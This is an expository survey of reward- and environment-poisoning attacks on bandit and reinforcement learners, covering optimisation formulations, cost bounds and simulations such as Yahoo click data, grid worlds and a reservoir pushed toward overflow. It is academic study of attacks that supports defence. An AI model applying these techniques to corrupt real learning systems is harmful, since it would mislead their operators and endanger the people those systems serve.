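In *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, Jun, Ma and colleagues (2018) put an attacker between the learner and its environment. In each round, the attacker sees which arm the learner pulled and the resulting reward, and can change that reward before the learner receives it. The attacker wants the learner to pull a suboptimal target arm, and succeeds if the share of rounds spent on other arms shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds, T, grows. The paper measures the size of the attack by the ℓ1 norm of the changes to the rewards.

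### Why it is cheap to lower the other rewards

Suppose the two actions in the running example are now arms. "Stay" has an average reward of 1, "move" has an average reward of 0, and "move" is the target. The condition x + y ≥ 1 + ε still applies, so with ε = 0.5 the attacker can either raise the reward for moving by 1.5 or lower the reward for staying by 1.5.

The attacker changes an arm's reward only in rounds when the learner pulls that arm. If the learner pulls "stay" 10 times in 10,000 rounds, lowering its reward by 1.5 each time takes a total change of 10 × 1.5 = 15. Raising the reward for "move" by 1.5 in the other 9,990 rounds takes a total change of 9,990 × 1.5 = 14,985.

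The learner pulls "stay" so rarely because "move" is the best arm according to the rewards it receives. Its guarantee of low regret now applies to the altered rewards, and it can keep that guarantee only if it pulls every other arm a number of times proportional to log T. The attacker changes only the rewards of those other arms, and because the learner pulls them so rarely, the total change is also proportional to log T. Jun and colleagues point out that an attacker who raises the target's reward instead must do so in almost every round, so the total change grows in proportion to T. Their simulations are consistent with this. A principal who is not allowed to punish has to use this second method.

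For a planning agent, a larger margin simply requires a larger change. An online learner also returns less often to an arm that looks much worse than the target, so a larger margin makes each change bigger but reduces how many the attacker needs. Against UCB, a common bandit algorithm, the number of pulls of such an arm is roughly a constant plus a multiple of (log T)/ε², where ε is the margin. Jun and colleagues found that an attacker who knows T in advance should let the margin grow with √(log T), which reduces the total change to the order of √(log T). They left open how small the total could be. Zuo (2020), in *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits*, proved the first lower bound and gave an attack that nearly reaches it, also with a total change on the order of √(log T).

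### Attackers who do not know the average rewards

In practice the attacker does not know the average rewards either, and has to estimate them from the rewards it intercepts. In Jun and colleagues' attack, whenever the learner pulls an arm other than the target, the attacker lowers the reward just enough to bring the average the learner sees for that arm below the target's by a set margin. The margin covers the error in the attacker's estimate and shrinks as the learner pulls the target more times.

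They designed versions of this attack for two algorithms. Epsilon-greedy pulls a random arm with a small probability, epsilon, which falls over time, and otherwise pulls the arm with the highest average so far. (This epsilon is unrelated to the margin.) UCB (upper confidence bound) adds a bonus to each arm's average, with larger bonuses for arms it has seldom tried, and pulls the arm with the highest total. The attack succeeds with high probability against both UCB and epsilon-greedy with its usual rate of exploration, while changing the rewards by a total of order log T.

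In a simulation with two arms whose average rewards differed by 0.1, epsilon-greedy pulled the worse arm in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds under attack and in 6 without it. Over ten million rounds, UCB pulled the worse arm in all but 2 under attack and in only 156 without it. Most of the total deducted from UCB's rewards came at the beginning, when a few large deductions made the better arm look so bad that the learner hardly ever returned to it.

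Liu and Shroff (2019), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, removed the need to know which algorithm the learner uses. Their attacker estimates how much better the pulled arm is than the target, adds an allowance for error in both arms' average rewards, and subtracts the result from the reward. With high probability, this works against any learner whose regret is of order log T, and the total change to the rewards is of the same order. In their simulations, this generality required a slightly larger total change than the attack of Jun and colleagues against epsilon-greedy, and a much larger one against UCB.

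Liu and Shroff concluded that no bandit algorithm can both perform well and resist online poisoning, although Lykouris and colleagues had already proposed a robust algorithm in 2018. The results differ because Lykouris and colleagues required the attacker to fix the changes for all arms before the learner chose one, whereas Liu and Shroff let the attacker see the choice before changing the reward. They also let the attacker change a reward by any amount, which would not be possible if, for example, every reward had to be 0 or 1.

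### Changing rewards after the event

Many websites record clicks during the day and update their algorithm at night. An attacker who gets into the records before the update faces a batch learner, one that learns from a fixed data set. *Data Poisoning Attacks in Contextual Bandits* (Ma, Jun and colleagues, 2018) studied this situation for learners that also receive a description of each user, called the context. The attacker chooses a target context and a target arm, for example users with certain political views and the article the attacker wants them to see.

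The learner in their study fits a linear model of each arm's reward and adds an exploration bonus, as UCB does. The attacker requires the target arm's estimated reward plus bonus to exceed every other arm's by at least ε in the target context. These conditions are linear in the changes to the recorded rewards, and the attacker minimizes the squared ℓ2 norm of those changes, so the attack is a quadratic program that standard software can solve.

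In one simulated trial with five arms, the target had the lowest total, 0.097. The attacker raised it to 0.605, lowered the two leading arms from 0.959 and 0.818 to 0.604, and left the other two unchanged. An online attacker would have had good reason to leave the target's rewards untouched. Here all the pulls had already happened, so a change to the target's rewards counted as much as an equal change to any other arm's, and spreading the changes across arms kept their ℓ2 norm smaller.

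Ma and colleagues also tested the attack on 8,000 recorded visits to Yahoo's front page, with 20 articles. A reward was 1 if the user clicked and 0 otherwise. The attacker had to alter 82 rewards to make the learner show the target article to the most common type of user, 9 for a moderately common type and 19 for the rarest. Every alteration added a click to the target article. Most recorded rewards were already 0, which left few clicks to remove from the other articles.

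These attacks changed at most about 1 per cent of the rewards. The attacks targeting the most common and the rarest types of user also each changed the article the learner would choose for about half of the test users. The attack targeting the moderately common type did so for 7.5 per cent. Ma and colleagues suggest that a defender could watch for such side effects.

They also found that the attack is impossible only when two conditions hold. The target context must be unrelated to every context recorded for the target arm and for some rival arm, so that changing those rewards doesn't affect the comparison between the two. The rival's exploration bonus must also be large enough to keep the target arm from winning by the required margin. With plentiful data, almost no contexts meet both conditions, so a learner with more records can be easier to steer.

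Liu and Shroff applied the same approach to bandits without contexts, again with an ℓ2 cost. In 1,000 simulated trials, each with five arms and 1,000 recorded rounds, every attack made the learner choose the target arm next with at least the required 95 per cent probability. The ℓ2 norm of the changes was less than 10 per cent of the norm of the original rewards for epsilon-greedy, 2 per cent for UCB and 5 per cent for Thompson sampling. Thompson sampling randomly draws a plausible average reward for each arm and pulls the arm with the highest draw.

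### From bandits to reinforcement learners

Zhu (2018), in *An Optimal Control View of Adversarial Machine Learning*, described all these attacks as control problems in which the learner is the system to be steered. For a bandit, the state comprises how often the learner has pulled each arm, the average reward it has seen from each, and the arm it has just chosen. The control input is the attacker's change to the reward. The attacker tries to minimize the sum, over all rounds, of the square of that change plus a fixed penalty whenever the learner pulls an arm other than the target.

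Zhu extended the goal to reinforcement learning agents, which an attacker could force to "learn a wrong policy useful to the adversary" by manipulating the rewards and states they experience. He worked out only the bandit case, and acknowledged that describing an attack as a control problem does not provide an efficient way to compute it. He also noted that this description applies to machine teaching, and so to personalised education. The following year, Ma, Sun and colleagues provided a solvable version of the problem for batch reinforcement learners.

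Zhang and Parkes used artificial rewards to teach a policy in 2008, and the machine-teaching overview by Zhu and colleagues also includes such rewards as a way to teach reinforcement learners. But Mei and Zhu, Jun and colleagues, Ma and colleagues, Liu and Shroff, and Zhu's control paper do not cite Zhang and Parkes. The 2018 papers on bandit attacks instead cite Ng, Harada and Russell on reward shaping. Ma and colleagues call their attack "adversarial reward shaping", although potential-based shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged and so could not achieve what their attacker wants.

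## 2019: Poisoning the rewards in a batch learner's data

An attacker targeting a bandit learner only has to make one action look better than the rest. In an environment with many states, changing one reward also changes the value of every state from which the agent can reach it, so the attacker has to work out all the changes together. Ma and colleagues' 2019 paper on policy poisoning solved this problem for a batch learner, where the attacker alters the rewards in the data before any learning happens. An earlier attack on Pong-playing agents altered pixels on the screen to make the agent choose the wrong move, without changing its policy.

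### The learner and the attacker

The data set consists of T records, each with a state, an action, a reward and the next state. The learner first estimates the environment from these records. P̂(s′ | s, a) is the share of the records of action a in state s that led to s′, and R̂(s, a) is the average reward over all records of action a in state s. Every action must appear at least once in every state for these estimates to be defined. The learner then computes the best policy as if both estimates were exact, a method called certainty equivalence.

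The attacker sees the whole data set before the learner does and knows how the learner makes its estimates. It can replace any recorded reward with any number, but it leaves the states and actions unchanged. The attack therefore doesn't change P̂, the learner's estimate of the transition probabilities, and the attacker can compute P̂ in advance. The attacker tries to make the learner adopt a target policy π† while keeping ‖r − r⁰‖ as small as possible, where r⁰ is the list of original rewards, r is the altered list, and the attacker chooses the norm.

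### The program

Ma and colleagues write the attack as follows:

minimise ‖r − r⁰‖ over r, R̂ and Q, subject to

1. R̂(s, a) = the average of r over the records of action a in state s;
2. Q(s, a) = R̂(s, a) + γ Σ P̂(s′ | s, a) Q(s′, π†(s′)), summed over s′;
3. Q(s, π†(s)) ≥ Q(s, a) + ε for every state s and every action a other than π†(s).

The second line is the Bellman equation, which links Q-values to rewards. For a learner seeking its best policy, the equation contains the maximum of Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′, which is not linear. Here the third line already makes π†(s′) the best action in every state s′, so the maximum always equals Q(s′, π†(s′)), and the attacker can replace it with that linear term without losing any solutions.

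All the constraints are now linear, and every norm in common use is convex, so a solver can find the attack that changes the rewards least without stopping at a local minimum. The third line, with the margin, is the same requirement that Zhang and Parkes imposed in their 2008 linear program, which Ma and colleagues do not cite.

### Why some attack always succeeds

An attacker who can rewrite the rewards can make this learner adopt any policy. The proof starts from the Q-values the attacker wants the learner to compute and works back to the rewards that produce them.

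1. Give the target action in every state a Q-value of ε, and every other action a Q-value of 0. The target action wins by ε everywhere.
2. Every state now has the value ε. Whatever the agent does, its future from the next step on is worth γε today.
3. A Q-value is the immediate reward plus this discounted future. The reward for the target action must therefore be ε − γε, and the reward for any other action must be −γε.
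4. Overwrite each recorded reward with the number for its state and action. The averages come out right, and the learner computes the Q-values of step 1.

The transition probabilities do not matter because all states have the same value. Adding the same amount to every reward does not change the policy, so the attacker can also add γε to each one. The reward is then ε for each target action and 0 for every other action. A rule confining rewards to the range from 0 to 1 would therefore not stop the attacker, provided ε is at most 1.

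The proof needs a separate reward for each action in each state, as the principal did to teach "always move". It also ignores the original rewards, so the attack it constructs may change them far more than necessary.

### The running example

Ma and colleagues gave the learner four records, one for each action in each state of the two-state environment. The target policy was "always move". They set ε = 1 and measured the size of the change to the rewards with the ℓ2 norm.

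As before, let x be the increase in the reward for moving and y the decrease in the reward for staying. The attacker minimises √(2x² + 2y²) subject to x + y ≥ 2. The minimum is √4 = 2, reached at x = y = 1. This swaps the two rewards, so moving now earns 1 and staying earns 0. The Q-values also swap, with staying falling from 10 to 9 and moving rising from 9 to 10, as the tables that Ma and colleagues published show.

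The principal's bonus of 2 for each move has an ℓ2 norm of about 2.83. The agent actually receives this bonus, whereas the attacker changes only the recorded rewards. A learner that trusts the altered data expects a total of 10 from always moving. In the true environment it gets 0, when it could have gotten 10 by staying.

### How much an attack costs

The cost depends on how badly the target policy compares with the alternatives in the original data. Let Q⁰ be the optimal Q-values for those data. Ma and colleagues define

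Δ(ε) = the largest value, over all states s, of [the best Q⁰(s, a) among the other actions − Q⁰(s, π†(s)) + ε],

or zero if that is negative. Δ(ε) is thus the shortfall of the target action in the state where it does worst, counting the margin it still has to gain. If the target already wins by ε in every state, Δ(ε) is zero and no attack is necessary.

For an ℓα norm, with α = 1, 2 or ∞, they prove that the cheapest attack costs

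at least ½(1 − γ) Δ(ε) n^(1/α) and at most ½(1 + γ) Δ(ε) T^(1/α),

where T is the number of records and n is the number for the least-recorded combination of state and action. For α = ∞, both powers equal 1.

The upper bound comes from an attack that closes the shortfall by raising the Q-value of every target action by Δ/2 and lowering all the others by Δ/2. Each reward is a Q-value minus the discounted value of what follows. The Q-value changes by Δ/2 and the discounted value by at most γΔ/2, so no reward has to change by more than (1 + γ)Δ/2.

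The lower bound comes from the state with the largest shortfall. Two Q-values there must move by Δ relative to each other, so at least one must move by at least Δ/2. If no estimated reward changes by more than d, no Q-value can change by more than d + γd + γ²d + …, which is d/(1 − γ). The attacker must therefore change some estimated reward, which is an average over at least n records, by at least (1 − γ)Δ/2.

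In the running example, Δ(1) = 10 − 9 + 1 = 2, T is 4 and n is 1. The lower bound is ½ × 0.1 × 2 = 0.1 and the upper bound is ½ × 1.9 × 2 × 2 = 3.8. The true cost of 2 lies between them, but the range is wide. With γ = 0.99, the ratio between the factors 1 + γ and 1 − γ in the bounds would rise from 19 to 199. The bounds are more useful for seeing what the cost depends on than for predicting it. An attacker can compute them from the clean data before solving anything, and a designer can also use the lower bound as a tolerance for errors in rewards.

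The upper bound grows with T under ℓ1 and with √T under ℓ2, but it does not grow under ℓ∞. The attacker therefore never has to change any single reward by more than (1 + γ)Δ(ε)/2, however long the data set is.

The number of records for each action also matters, because the learner uses only average rewards. Suppose the data set contained 99 records of staying and one of moving in each of the two states. To lower the average for staying by 2 in both states, the attacker would have to deduct 2 from each of 198 records, a total change of 396. To raise the average for moving by 2, it would have to add 2 to each of two records, a total change of 4. The online attacker against a bandit had the opposite incentive, to change the rewards of the other arms, because the learner pulled the target arm most. Data collected by a competent agent will contain few examples of a bad target policy, so the attacker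 can raise their rewards with a small total change.

### Two grid worlds

Ma and colleagues then ran the attack on two mazes. The data held one record for each action in each cell, and the attack used ε = 0.1 and the ℓ2 norm. In the first maze, entering a white cell earns −1, entering a grey cell −10 and reaching the goal 2, after which the agent stays there and earns 0 forever. The attacker wanted the agent to switch to a shorter route through two grey cells. The attack succeeded with a change to the rewards of norm 2.64, compared with 21.61 for the original rewards.

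Discounting explains the pattern of changes. On Ma and colleagues' map, the deductions along the old route start at 0.572 and shrink by a tenth at each step, to 0.200. A reward further from the start counts for less in the comparison between the two routes, and the smallest sufficient change under the ℓ2 norm alters each reward in proportion to its influence on that comparison.

By far the largest change is an increase of 2.139 at the goal. A policy has to prescribe an action even there, and the attacker had chosen "go up", which leaves the agent where it is. After the attack, the agent can stay at the goal by going up and collect 2.139 at every step forever. This makes the goal so attractive that the agent crosses the grey cells to get there sooner.

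In the second maze, the agent can finish at a near goal worth 1 or a far one worth 2, and every step subtracts 1. The agent originally goes to the near goal. The attacker redirects it to the far one with a change to the rewards of norm 0.38, compared with a reward norm of 11.09.

The norm of the rewards is a poor yardstick for these attacks, although the comparisons based on it make them look small. In the two-state environment, the original rewards have a norm of √2, so the attack, with a size of 2, is larger than the rewards. If every reward were 100 higher, the agent would behave the same way and the same attack would still work, but the norm of the rewards would be about 201 and the attack would seem to change them by only 1 per cent. Δ(ε) avoids this problem because adding a constant to every reward does not change it.

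### Attacks that change only a few rewards

Under the ℓ1 norm, spreading a change over many records does not reduce its size, so the attacker does best to concentrate the change where each unit has the most effect. The attack is therefore usually sparse, leaving most records untouched.

In the first maze, the ℓ1 attack changed only one reward, raising the reward for going up at the goal by 3.27. The agent collects this reward again at every step, so with a discount factor of 0.9, each unit added there is worth ten units on arrival. This attack is possible only because the task does not end when the agent reaches the goal. In the second maze, Ma and colleagues changed 12 of 124 rewards by a total of 1.05.

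The ℓ1 norm measures the total change, not the number of records changed, so the attack that minimizes it does not always change the fewest records. In the two-state environment with ε = 1, the smallest possible total is 4, which the attacker can reach by adding 2 to the reward for moving in each state. Changing only the reward for moving out of A, from 0 to about 4.22, would also work, but the total would be slightly larger.

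Ma and colleagues suggest that sparse attacks can be easier to carry out and harder to detect. They did not test detection, and a single reward of 3.27 at a goal where every other action earns 0 might stand out. Later work has sometimes overstated their result. *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) credits them, along with Rakhsha and colleagues, with proving that changing a small part of the rewards or transitions can completely control the learned policy. The 2019 paper proves that some change to the rewards always works, but it shows that a few changes are enough only in experiments on particular targets.

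### A vehicle with a continuous state

A table of rewards cannot describe a vehicle whose position and speed can take any value. For such systems Ma and colleagues attacked a linear quadratic regulator, a standard controller in engineering. It assumes that the next state is a linear function of the current state and the control signal, plus noise, and that the loss is a quadratic function of both. Under these assumptions the best control signal is always

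a = Ks + k,

where s is the state, K is a matrix and k is a fixed vector. The learner estimates the dynamics and the loss from the data and computes K and k from the estimates.

This structure limits the attacker to policies that are linear in the state, since the learner produces no others, and the attacker cannot induce many of those either. Take a single coordinate with s′ = s + a. For any quadratic loss the learner fits, the best K lies between −1 and 0. The attacker can move the point the controller steers towards, or make the controller steer more gently. It cannot make the controller push away from that point in proportion to its distance (K above 0) or overshoot it every time (K below −1). In a table, the attacker can alter the reward for each action in each state separately, whereas in the vehicle experiment all the rewards affect the policy only through a formula with 18 free numbers.

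Ma and colleagues ensured that the target policy was reachable by choosing a loss function for the attacker and computing the optimal policy for it. The exact attack is also hard to calculate, because the learner fits its loss function by solving its own optimisation problem, with constraints on the matrices in the loss. They moved those constraints from the learner's problem to the attacker's. This makes the attacker's problem convex but excludes some attacks that would work, so the solution may change the rewards more than necessary.

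The simulated vehicle moves in a plane, and its state is two coordinates and two velocities. With clean data, it learns to drive from (1, 1) to the origin, but the attacker wants it to stop near (0, 1). The training data come from 400 steps with random forces. Changing the rewards by 0.73 in ℓ2 norm, compared with 112.94 for the original rewards, makes the learned policy match the target to every digit printed in the paper. Under the ℓ1 norm, changing 10 of the 400 rewards by a total of 5.44 is enough.

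The attack has a modest target. It leaves K practically unchanged and shifts only k, from almost zero to (−0.01, 1.35), so the vehicle drives as before but to a different place.

All of these 2019 problems are small, and the learner in each solves its estimated environment exactly. An additional reviewer of the paper by Ma and colleagues found the problems far from real applications.

### False cost signals and Q-learning

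A Q-learner adjusts its Q-values a little after each action, using the reward it has just received, and never estimates the environment. In *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning Under Adversarial Manipulations on Cost Signals*, Huang and Zhu (2019) worked out which false signals would lead such a learner to a target policy. They follow the engineering convention of having the agent minimize costs rather than maximize rewards.

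Their attacker always reports the same false cost for the same action in the same state. They call such attacks "stealthy", however large the falsification, because they think consistency makes them hard to detect. If the false costs are bounded and the learner reduces its step size in the usual way, its Q-values converge to the correct ones for the false costs, which are the same values a planner would compute from those costs.

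The learner adopts the target policy exactly when

c̃(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) > V(s)

for every state s and every action a other than the target's. Here c̃ is the false cost and V(s) is the total discounted cost of following the target policy from s, also computed with false costs. This is the inequality from batch poisoning with its direction reversed, since lower is now better, and without a margin. Huang and Zhu likewise propose to minimise the distance between true and false costs subject to these conditions. Because their inequality is strict, this minimum does not exist, which is the difficulty that a margin removes.

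The main example is a hydroelectric reservoir whose water level can be full, medium or low. At each level, the agent can open or shut the turbine valve. At the full level, shutting the valve costs 30 and opening it costs −5, where a negative cost is income from electricity. The discount factor is 0.8. The best policy opens the valve at the full and medium levels and shuts it at the low level.

Suppose the attacker wants the valve shut when the reservoir is full, which would cause an overflow. The true Q-values at that level are 8.71 for shutting and −26.61 for opening, a gap of about 35.3. Huang and Zhu multiply half the gap, 17.66, by 1 − γ to get 3.53, the radius of what they call the robust region. To succeed, the attacker must change at least one cost by at least that much. The lower bound of Ma and colleagues gives the same value under the ℓ∞ norm with the margin set to zero.

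The guarantee is conservative, because solving the inequalities for this target shows that the attacker has to change at least one cost by 17.66, five times the radius. One successful attack lowers the cost of shutting the valve at the full level by slightly more than 17.66 and raises every other cost by the same amount.

A second target policy shuts the valve at the full level and opens it at the other two. Huang and Zhu first choose false costs of 3, 2 and 1 for the target actions at the three levels. The conditions then require the other actions to cost more than 7.4, −2.34 and −0.66 respectively. They choose 10.86, −1.34 and 0.34, and the resulting Q-values favour the target action at every level.

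Huang and Zhu prove that the attacker can achieve this target by falsifying costs only at the full level, whatever the true costs at the medium and low levels. The attacker assigns extremely high costs to both actions at the full level, with the higher cost for opening the valve. The agent then opens the valve at the medium and low levels to keep the reservoir from filling, and keeps it shut if the reservoir fills anyway.

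Such calculations require the attacker to know the transition probabilities. They also measure the size of an attack by how far the table of false costs is from the true one, so intervening at every step for a year counts for no more than doing so for a day, whereas attackers of bandits had to count every intervention.

Huang and Zhu (2020), in *Manipulating Reinforcement Learning*, extended the analysis to temporal-difference learning, in which an agent estimates the value of a policy it already follows. In a simulated random walk through 20 states, they raised the cost at the last state from 1 to 20. The learner represented all 20 values with one quadratic curve, so the false cost also distorted its estimates for other states. They proved that the estimates shift by at most 1/(1 − γ) times the size of the falsification, when both are averaged over the states in the same way.

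## 2020: Poisoning the environment of planning and learning agents

The attackers in the previous section falsified rewards or costs and left the transition probabilities alone. At the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2020, Rakhsha and colleagues presented two kinds of attack, together called environment poisoning: reward poisoning, which changes the rewards, and dynamics poisoning, which changes where the agent's actions lead. They argue that the dynamics are the more natural target in some applications. In inventory management, the next state depends on supply and demand, and for a conversational agent, the state is the history of the conversation. A customer could change the inventory transitions by placing false orders, without touching the rewards. Ten years earlier, Rabinovich and colleagues had changed dynamics to teach a learner.

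The paper covers planning agents and online learners. A planning agent computes the best policy for a complete model of the environment that the attacker has already altered. An online learner starts without a model and receives altered rewards or altered next states as it acts. The attacker does not have to know the agent's algorithm, but it does have to know the true rewards and transition probabilities, an assumption that later research relaxed. The margin ε applies here to average reward per step.

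Rakhsha and colleagues released an extended version in November 2020 and published it in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2021. It lets the attacker change rewards and dynamics together and also covers discounted rewards.

### Why the neighbours are enough

The attacker only has to compare the target policy with its neighbours, the policies that differ from it in one state. With |S| states and |A| actions, this takes |S|(|A| − 1) comparisons instead of |A|^|S| − 1. The paper's main example has four states and two actions, so the attacker needs 4 comparisons instead of 15.

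The proof uses an identity that links average rewards to Q-values. Let ρ(π) be the average reward of policy π, and μ′(s) the share of its time that another policy π′ spends in state s. Then

ρ(π) − ρ(π′) = Σ μ′(s) [Q(s, π(s)) − Q(s, π′(s))], summed over s,

where the Q-values are those of π. (With average rewards, a Q-value counts how far the agent's rewards exceed the policy's average, since a plain total would be infinite.) Only the states where the two policies differ contribute to the sum. The argument then runs as follows:

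1. Suppose the target beats every neighbour by ε. By the identity, its action has the highest Q-value in every state, so the target is the only optimal policy.
2. Take any policy that differs from the target in several states. Since the target has a higher average, the identity shows that in at least one of those states the policy would improve by switching to the target's action.
3. Make that switch and repeat. The average never falls, and after enough switches only one difference is left.
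4. The result is a neighbour that does at least as well as the policy in step 2. The target beats this neighbour by ε, so it beats that policy by at least ε too.

### Changing the rewards

An invented environment with two states, High and Low, illustrates what the attacker has to calculate. The agent receives a reward of 1 for each step in High and 0 for each step in Low, whatever action it takes. The action "stay" keeps the agent where it is with probability 0.9, and "switch" moves it to the other state with probability 0.9. Each action has the opposite effect with probability 0.1.

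The target policy is to switch in both states. An agent following it spends half its time in High and averages 0.5. One neighbour stays in High and switches in Low, which keeps it in High 90 per cent of the time, for an average of 0.9. The other switches in High and stays in Low, and averages 0.1. With ε = 0.1, the target already beats the second neighbour by the required margin, so the attacker only has to make it beat the first.

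It can do this by lowering the reward for staying in High. The neighbour collects that reward in 90 per cent of its steps, so each unit of reduction lowers its average by 0.9. Its average has to fall from 0.9 to 0.4, and the reward must therefore fall by 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. Rakhsha and colleagues define this quantity for every state s and off-target action a as

χ(s, a) = [ρ(neighbour) − ρ(target) + ε] / μ(s),

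or zero if that is negative, where μ(s) is the share of time the neighbour spends in s.

Lowering every off-target reward by χ always works. The target policy never collects those rewards, and each neighbour collects only one of them, so the attacker can deal with the neighbours one at a time without disturbing what it has already done. The smallest attack may also change the rewards for the target's own actions. It solves the program

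minimise ‖R̂ − R‖ over R̂, subject to ρ(target) ≥ ρ(neighbour) + ε for every neighbour,

where R̂ are the altered rewards and both averages use them. An average is the sum of the rewards weighted by the share of time the agent spends in each state. Those shares depend only on the policy and the transitions, so here they are fixed numbers, the constraints are linear, and a solver can find the optimum.

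In the invented environment, the cheapest attack under the ℓ∞ norm raises both rewards for switching by about 0.28 and lowers the reward for staying in High by the same amount. This halves the largest single change. In general, Rakhsha and colleagues prove that the cost lies between

(α/2) · max χ(s, a) and ‖χ‖.

The upper bound is the cost of changing off-target rewards alone. The lower bound adapts the proof of Ma and colleagues, replacing 1 − γ from the discounted case with α, the smallest total probability that the next-state distributions of any two state-action pairs have in common. In High, "stay" and "switch" lead to High and Low with probabilities (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), which overlap by 0.2. The lower bound is then about 0.06, compared with a true cost of 0.28 and an upper bound of 0.56. If two state-action pairs can never lead to the same state, α is zero and the lower bound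 gives no information.

### Changing the dynamics

For dynamics poisoning, Rakhsha and colleagues add up the absolute changes in the next-state probabilities for each state and action, then take a norm of these sums. Shifting a probability of 0.3 from one next state to another counts as 0.6, because one probability falls by 0.3 and the other rises by 0.3.

The problem looks much the same as before, with P̂ in place of R̂, but it is much harder to solve. The share of time an agent spends in each state now depends on what the attacker does. For any policy, the shares satisfy

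μ(s) = Σ P̂(s | s′, π(s′)) μ(s′), summed over s′,

because the agent can only be in s if it arrived from somewhere. Both factors on the right are now unknown, and a constraint with products of unknowns is not linear. The set of solutions is generally not convex either, so a solver that improves the attack in small steps can stop at one that is only locally the cheapest.

The problem may also have no solution. The attacker can change how often the agent collects each reward but not the rewards themselves. If all the rewards lie within ε of one another, no policy's average reward can exceed every other policy's by ε.

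Another constraint requires every transition to keep at least a fraction δ of its original probability, which keeps the environment ergodic. Rakhsha and colleagues set δ to 0.0001 in their simulations, so the attacker can make a transition almost impossible. They warn that a very small δ has drawbacks for the attacker, because the agent may need a very long time to get from one state to another. An online learner will then take longer to learn, and a planning agent's long-run average reward may be a poor guide to what it earns in a limited time. Their lower bound on the cost of dynamics poisoning is proportional to δ, so at 0.0001 it is close to zero.

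Rakhsha and colleagues give a condition under which dynamics poisoning is certain to be possible. The attacker leaves the transitions of the target's actions alone and redirects the other actions towards a "sink", the state with the lowest value under the target policy. An agent that departs from the target then usually lands in the worst place available. For every off-target action a that is not already bad enough, the condition is

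R(s, π†(s)) − R(s, a) + B(s) − V_min − δ(V_max − V_min) ≥ ε(1 + D).

Here π† is the target policy, B(s) is the expected value of the next state under that policy, and V_min and V_max are the lowest and highest state values. The left side compares the target's action with an action that leads to the sink as often as δ allows. D is the longest average time the target policy takes to get from one state to another, and it appears because the margin applies to average rewards. An agent that departs from the target only in s may return there as rarely as once every 1 + D steps, so each departure may have to reduce its total reward by as much as ε(1 + D) to lower its average by ε.

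In the invented environment, the sink is Low. Under the target policy, High is worth about 0.56 more than Low. Switching in High leads to Low 90 per cent of the time, so even if staying always led there, it would be worse than switching by only 0.1 × 0.56 = 0.056. The target policy takes 1/0.9 ≈ 1.1 steps on average to get from one state to the other, so 1 + D is about 2.1. The largest possible margin is therefore 0.056/2.1, or just under 0.027. The reward attacker could achieve any margin by changing the rewards enough.

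An attacker who can also change the transitions of the target's actions can do better here. Suppose the attacker swaps the effects of the two actions in High, so that "switch" usually keeps the agent there and "stay" usually sends it to Low. The target policy now averages 0.9 and both neighbours average 0.5, a margin of 0.4. But an agent that follows the target policy still spends 90 per cent of its time in High, as it did under the best policy before the attack. An attacker who wants the agent to visit Low more often therefore gains nothing from the swap, and would have to leave the transitions of the target's actions unchanged.

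Forbidding changes to those transitions also makes the calculation easy. The values of all states under the target policy are then known in advance, and the condition for beating a neighbour becomes

V(s) − Q(s, a) ≥ ε/μ(s),

where μ(s) is again the neighbour's share of time in s. The Q-value is linear in the probabilities P̂(s′ | s, a), so only the right-hand side could still cause trouble. But 1/μ(s) is the average number of steps between the neighbour's visits to s, which is

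1 + Σ P̂(s′ | s, a) T(s′, s), summed over s′,

where T(s′, s) is the expected time the target policy takes to get from s′ to s. The neighbour follows the target policy everywhere except in s, so the attacker can calculate these times in advance. The whole condition is then linear. It also involves only one off-target action, so the problem splits into |S|(|A| − 1) small ones that a solver can handle separately.

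For the general dynamics attack, Rakhsha and colleagues generate a pool of altered environments in which the target policy earns more reward than in the original. They solve the easy problem starting from each and keep the solution that changes the original environment least. On a chain of 100 states, this took about 157 seconds, compared with 1.2 seconds for the attack that does not change the target policy's transitions. The general reward attack took less than a second.

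### Changing both together

The extended version by Rakhsha and colleagues gives each state-action pair a combined cost of C_r times the change in its reward plus C_p times the total change in its next-state probabilities. For each action, the attacker can then change the reward or the probabilities, whichever has the lower cost.

The paper shows how to compare the two. To make an off-target action less attractive, the attacker has to lower its Q-value. Spending one unit of cost on the reward lowers the Q-value by 1/C_r. Spending it on the dynamics, by shifting probability from a state with value V(s′) to the sink, lowers the Q-value by

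γ [V(s′) − V_min] / (2C_p).

The 2 is there because shifted probability counts twice. In the simulations, C_r is 3, C_p is 1 and γ is 0.99, so redirecting the agent takes a smaller weighted change than lowering the reward whenever the state it would have reached is worth at least 0.68 more than the sink. The attack that the paper uses for its upper bound starts with the most valuable next states and redirects the agent away from them as long as this requires the smaller weighted change. It then lowers the reward to make up any remaining difference.

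Because the attacker can always lower rewards, a joint attack always exists, even where dynamics poisoning alone would fail. The smallest joint attack is no larger than the smallest attack on rewards or dynamics alone, since either of those is also a joint attack. But the general joint problem also contains products of unknowns, so Rakhsha and colleagues again solve it approximately. With 100 states, this took 273 seconds, compared with 1.3 seconds when they allowed only off-target changes.

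### The planning agent in simulation

The main test environment is a chain of four states, s₀ to s₃, in which the agent can go left or right. An action succeeds with probability 0.9, and otherwise the agent lands in a random state. Rewards depend only on the state: 0.5 in s₁ and s₂, and −0.5 in s₃. The researchers varied the reward in s₀ between −5 and 5. The target policy is to go right in every state.

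Rakhsha and colleagues increased the margin from 0 to 1 and measured the size of the attack's changes with the ℓ∞ norm. Reward poisoning required larger changes as the margin grew but was always possible. They found no way to poison the dynamics for margins above 0.85, but the general method searches from a limited pool of starting points and could have missed a solution, so the true limit may be somewhat higher. The extended version reports a limit of 0.75 for discounted rewards with γ = 0.99.

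Attacks often needed much smaller changes when they could alter the outcomes of the target policy's actions as well as those of other actions. This held for attacks on rewards, as in the invented environment, and for attacks on dynamics. In the extended version, changing both rewards and dynamics could also require much less change overall than changing only one. The results were similar in a second environment, which had nine states and was modelled on a navigation task.

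### How regret limits the learner's departures

An online learner may never settle on one policy, so the attacker needs another definition of success. Rakhsha and colleagues use the average mismatch, the share of steps in which the learner's action differs from the target policy's. The attacker wants this share to approach zero as the run gets longer.

To attack a learning agent, the attacker first computes an altered environment in which the target policy is best by a margin of ε, as it would against a planning agent. Then, whenever the learner acts, the attacker gives it a reward or a next state drawn from the altered environment. The learner has no access to the true environment, so it learns to do well in the altered one.

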